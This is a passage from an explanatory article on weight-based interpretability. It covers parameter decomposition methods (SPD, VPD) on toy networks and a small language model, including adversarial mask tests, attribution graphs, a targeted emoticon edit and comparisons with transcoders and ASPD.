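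The researchers then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network. SPD split this matrix into two subcomponents, both used on almost every input, and left the rest of its capacity unused. A sparse dictionary for the same layer could keep lowering its loss by adding narrower latents.

The two methods gave different results for another toy network, which approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function. For the weights leading out, APD also found 100 pieces, whereas SPD found 50 that were always active together, in effect a single component of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a poor choice of *k*. That seems plausible, but a discrepancy like this would be harder to resolve in a language model.

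### Which pieces an input needs

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the method to a small language model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published their version in May 2026 as adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It has four aims:

- Faithfulness to the parameters: the subcomponents add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix makes each sum exact, and training keeps it small.
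- Minimality: each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: any set of subcomponents that includes the ones an input needs gives the same output on that input.
- Simplicity: each subcomponent contains as little computation as possible.

The second and third aims rely on causal importance, a number *g* between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. Removing all or part of a subcomponent should not change the output if *g* is 0, but the subcomponent has to stay if *g* is 1. Measuring *g* by trial and error would take far too many runs, so a second network learns to predict it from the model's activations.

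During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always has a mask of 1, while one with *g* = 0.25 can have any mask from 0.25 to 1. The masked model must still predict nearly the same probabilities for the next token as the original. On its own, this requirement would push every *g* to 1, which forbids any removal. The minimality loss pulls the other way by adding up *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents, for some positive power *p*.

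SPD draws each *r* at random. VPD does this too, but it also uses gradients to search for the values of *r* that damage the predictions most, and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

### Why any combination of removals must be safe

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded subcomponents at once. If one subcomponent raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both changes nothing, so this test would count both as unneeded. But removing only one of them changes the logit, so VPD counts both as important.

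A lookup table would also pass the weaker test. Suppose a layer passes on vectors of two numbers unchanged, and its inputs lie along three directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, spaced 120 degrees apart. Someone could give each direction its own subcomponent, *dd*ᵀ, and add a leftover term so that everything sums to the layer's weights. On the input *d*₁, the first subcomponent alone produces the correct output. But if the other two stay on, the output is 1.5 × *d*₁, and if only the second stays on, it is *d*₁ − 0.5 × *d*₂, which points in the wrong direction. This decomposition therefore fails the stricter test, whereas two perpendicular subcomponents pass it. Unlike reconstruction and sparsity, the stricter test protects against a dictionary with one entry per input.

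Simplicity needs a rule of its own, because a single rank-one piece can serve two purposes. In the second egg-and-cube network, the blue-egg detector reads colour + shape, and the red-cube detector reads −colour − shape. These are opposite ends of one direction, so one subcomponent can supply both detectors. Each picture needs one subcomponent whether or not the two are merged, so minimality cannot separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such double use, and added a penalty that rises slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is important:

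*g* × log₂(1 + how often the subcomponent is important in the batch)

For 400 pictures divided equally among the four objects, the penalty per picture is 7.7 with two merged subcomponents and 6.7 with four separate ones. (All the important ones have *g* = 1 here.)

The first egg-and-cube network, which only adds up scores, could have the same weight matrix as the other network but no ReLU. The red cube's score would then matter even on a picture of a blue egg, so every picture would need two subcomponents if they were separate but only one if they were merged. By VPD's criteria, that network would therefore have two subcomponents and the other network four, even though their activations are identical. However, neither of the two would be colour or shape, because every picture has both and the network never uses one without the other.

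### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were in use after training. On average, each token needed 205 subcomponents.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Share of original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
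| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the others reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. Much of what the model learned later must depend on subcomponents that the decomposition treats as removable.

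After an adversary had searched for harmful masks for 20 steps, the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 when the researchers zeroed every matrix. So the decomposition falls well short of the rule that every combination of removals is safe. Bushnaq and colleagues would like it to be more robust, but they don't think full robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from circuits that hardly matter. They have no settled view on how much robustness is enough.

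They compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents. When they replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the prediction loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units did, under three ways of counting those units. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had trained on each layer's output. This advantage disappeared when they matched the training objectives, though VPD still transferred better to objectives it had not trained on.

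The result on feature splitting is more distinctive. In this model, the number of transcoder latents in use rose almost in step with dictionary size, but VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half, the same, twice or four times the capacity of the main run. The researchers counted subcomponents slightly differently here. Reconstruction and sparsity also stayed about the same, so the extra capacity went unused. VPD therefore gives researchers a number of pieces that doesn't depend on how many they asked for, which SAEs have not done.

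A stable number of subcomponents doesn't guarantee that they make sense, so the researchers also tested whether each subcomponent was active on similar texts. A language model saw several examples that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder latents, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### One query piece, two behaviours

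An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key, computed from the earlier one. Once the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs. Each pair contributes

(reading of the query subcomponent) × (match between the two in this head, at this distance) × (reading of the key subcomponent)

In the model's second layer, most of these subcomponents have substantial weights in several of the six heads, so a behaviour need not belong to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced four pairs:

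| Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 316, almost always active | 329, almost always active | Attention to the last few tokens |
| 316, almost always active | 119, active on punctuation and line breaks | Attention to boundaries in the text, often further back |
| 308, active on verbs like "is" and "seems" | 218, active on "it" | Detection of phrases like "it is" |
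| 308, active on verbs like "is" and "seems" | 485, active on "there", "here" and "it" | Detection of phrases like "there is" |

Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect on this pattern. Attention to the previous token is spread over several heads here, although it is usually attributed to a single head. The head where it is strongest also takes part in the boundary behaviour. This could help explain why lists of whole heads separated tasks so poorly.

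The table is good evidence for the structural account because a subcomponent's effect depends on what it is combined with. Subcomponent 316 takes part in two behaviours, and its partner determines which. Subcomponent 308 reads a strong signal on most verbs of its kind, but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. After "she" or "they", no suitable key is present, so the same reading has little effect.

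The detectors are also less precise than their descriptions suggest. The pair for "it is" often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so a label like "detects *it is*" would be misleading.

### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To see how, Bushnaq and colleagues built an attribution graph, in which the nodes are subcomponents at particular tokens and the edges are gradient estimates of the subcomponents' direct effects on one another. They then learned new importances for this prediction and dropped the nodes that were unnecessary for it.

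They pruned the nodes in two ways. The first removed nodes and checked only that the prediction was preserved, which left six nodes. The second also required the prediction to be preserved under random and adversarial masks on the dropped nodes, which left 150.

| Version of the model | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.586 |
| Six nodes alone | 0.895 |
| Six nodes, with an adversary controlling the rest | below 0.0005 |
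| 150 nodes, with an adversary controlling the rest | 0.443 |

The six nodes form two paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Removing this path's final subcomponent from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow a verb. Because the six nodes do better than the whole model, they cannot be a full account of what it does. They leave out the subcomponents that suppress other predictions.

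A prompt with an unclosed bracket gives a better reason to trust the larger graphs. The model predicts ">" after "<u,v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing a set of second-layer attention subcomponents from the original model at "v" cuts this to 0.015. Removing them from the graph cuts it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but leaves it near 1 when the researchers use the importances themselves as masks. Only the adversarial version predicted the effect of removing the subcomponents from the original model.

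Bushnaq and colleagues think that the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, because researchers have usually looked for the smallest set of parts that is enough to produce a behaviour. The earlier example of two backup connections is a small case of this. But a graph with 150 nodes for one word of a simple sentence is hard to follow, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain every node. The edges also only estimate how much one subcomponent influences another on one prompt. They don't give the function that connects the two, so nobody could run the graph as a program.

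### From ":)" to ":o"

If each subcomponent reads one thing and writes another, it should be possible to change what it writes without changing what it reads. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. In one MLP matrix, they found six subcomponents that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and barely active on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these subcomponents with a scaled-up version of the direction for the token "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

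They compared this with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank update to the same matrix. They measured side effects as changes in the model's other predictions, within 20 tokens of the emoticon and across the whole dataset. Near the emoticon, a LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, but it had more across the dataset. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

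So ordinary training works better when there are enough examples, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable task. The comparison also depends on the decomposition, because they used the edited subcomponent to find the LoRA's training examples and measured success only on tokens where that subcomponent was active. The test therefore doesn't show what happens to emoticons that mainly use the other five subcomponents. Still, the edit required no training, and its effect was predictable from what the subcomponent read and wrote, which is useful evidence that the subcomponent is a real unit of the computation.

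### From pieces to mechanisms

A mechanism can involve more than one rank-one piece, so the method also groups subcomponents into larger components. In SPD's toy networks, the right groups were obvious. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an algorithm that merges subcomponents whose importances rise and fall together. It continues as long as merging shortens the description of which ones are necessary for each token. One resulting component responds to opening angle brackets and includes pieces of the value matrices in two layers.

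They rarely used the groups, because most single subcomponents already had a clear meaning. They also didn't tune the algorithm carefully. It compares importances only at the same token, so it would miss the pairing of subcomponent 308 with 218, since one is important at the verb and the other at an earlier "it". A description of the mechanism has to include combinations like this.

The component account describes the individual pieces well, since researchers can list about 10,000 of them, label most of them and edit one at a time. The structural account is right about mechanisms, which the list alone doesn't identify. For example, attention to recent tokens and attention to text boundaries use the same query piece but pair it with different pieces, and predicting "her" depends on pieces from several layers working together. Weight decomposition therefore gives the structural account better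 parts, but identifying a mechanism still requires knowing how they are arranged.

### Bushnaq's animals, still untested

Bushnaq argued for starting from the weights partly because the same activations can have two correct lists of features, as in his example of animals and attributes. In principle, parameter decomposition avoids counting the same activations twice, because its subcomponents have to add up to the weights, not to the activation vector. One subcomponent could read the "elephant" feature and another the "size" feature, and both could belong to the same decomposition.

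No published experiment has shown the method recovering two overlapping lists. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* has no toy network with this structure, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't look for it in the language model. The nearest result comes from the toy network with the identity matrix, where five subcomponents write into a two-dimensional space and two read from it. This shows that neighbouring matrices can divide the same space differently. But the two subcomponents that read from the space are always active together and could point in any pair of independent directions, so they aren't a second list of meaningful features.

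One could test this directly by building the network with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, giving it some circuits that use the animals and some that use the attributes, and checking whether the subcomponents read both sets of directions. This network might be a hard case for adversarial masking, because when an elephant is present, the circuits for other animals also pick up small readings, and an adversary could keep only those that push the output in the same direction.

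### Scale, cost and outside tests

VPD takes a lot of compute even on a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The network that predicts causal importance is a transformer with eight layers. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also has an output for every subcomponent, and each training step needs extra runs to find harmful masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of data might take less compute.

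Goodfire has released its code, but there is little independent evidence about VPD. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compares VPD with its own method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. In the odd-one-out test on Gemma-2-2B, VPD's subcomponents scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while ASPD's scored 0.62. VPD's subcomponents also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 between pairs, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. VPD's scores improved when it was also trained to reproduce the matrix's own output, but they did not reach ASPD's level.

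Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they decomposed single matrices where Goodfire had decomposed a whole model, so their test isn't a replication. It still suggests that good results on four layers may not carry over to deeper models. They attribute VPD's weak results partly to the training signal, which is taken from the final predictions and, in a deep model, has to pass back through many layers before it reaches the matrix being decomposed.

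ASPD avoids the problem by training on the output of the matrix itself. It also ties each weight piece to one latent in a dictionary for the activations, and the piece is on only when its latent is. Cao and colleagues say this helps choose among the many possible splits of a matrix, and they used ASPD on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. But they left out VPD's tests of removing pieces in any combination, because those had mixed or harmful effects in their setting. ASPD's latents must also add up to the activation vector, a requirement that Bushnaq's animals and attributes can't meet together. A method that scales better because it relies on activations could therefore lose the ability to find overlapping lists of features.
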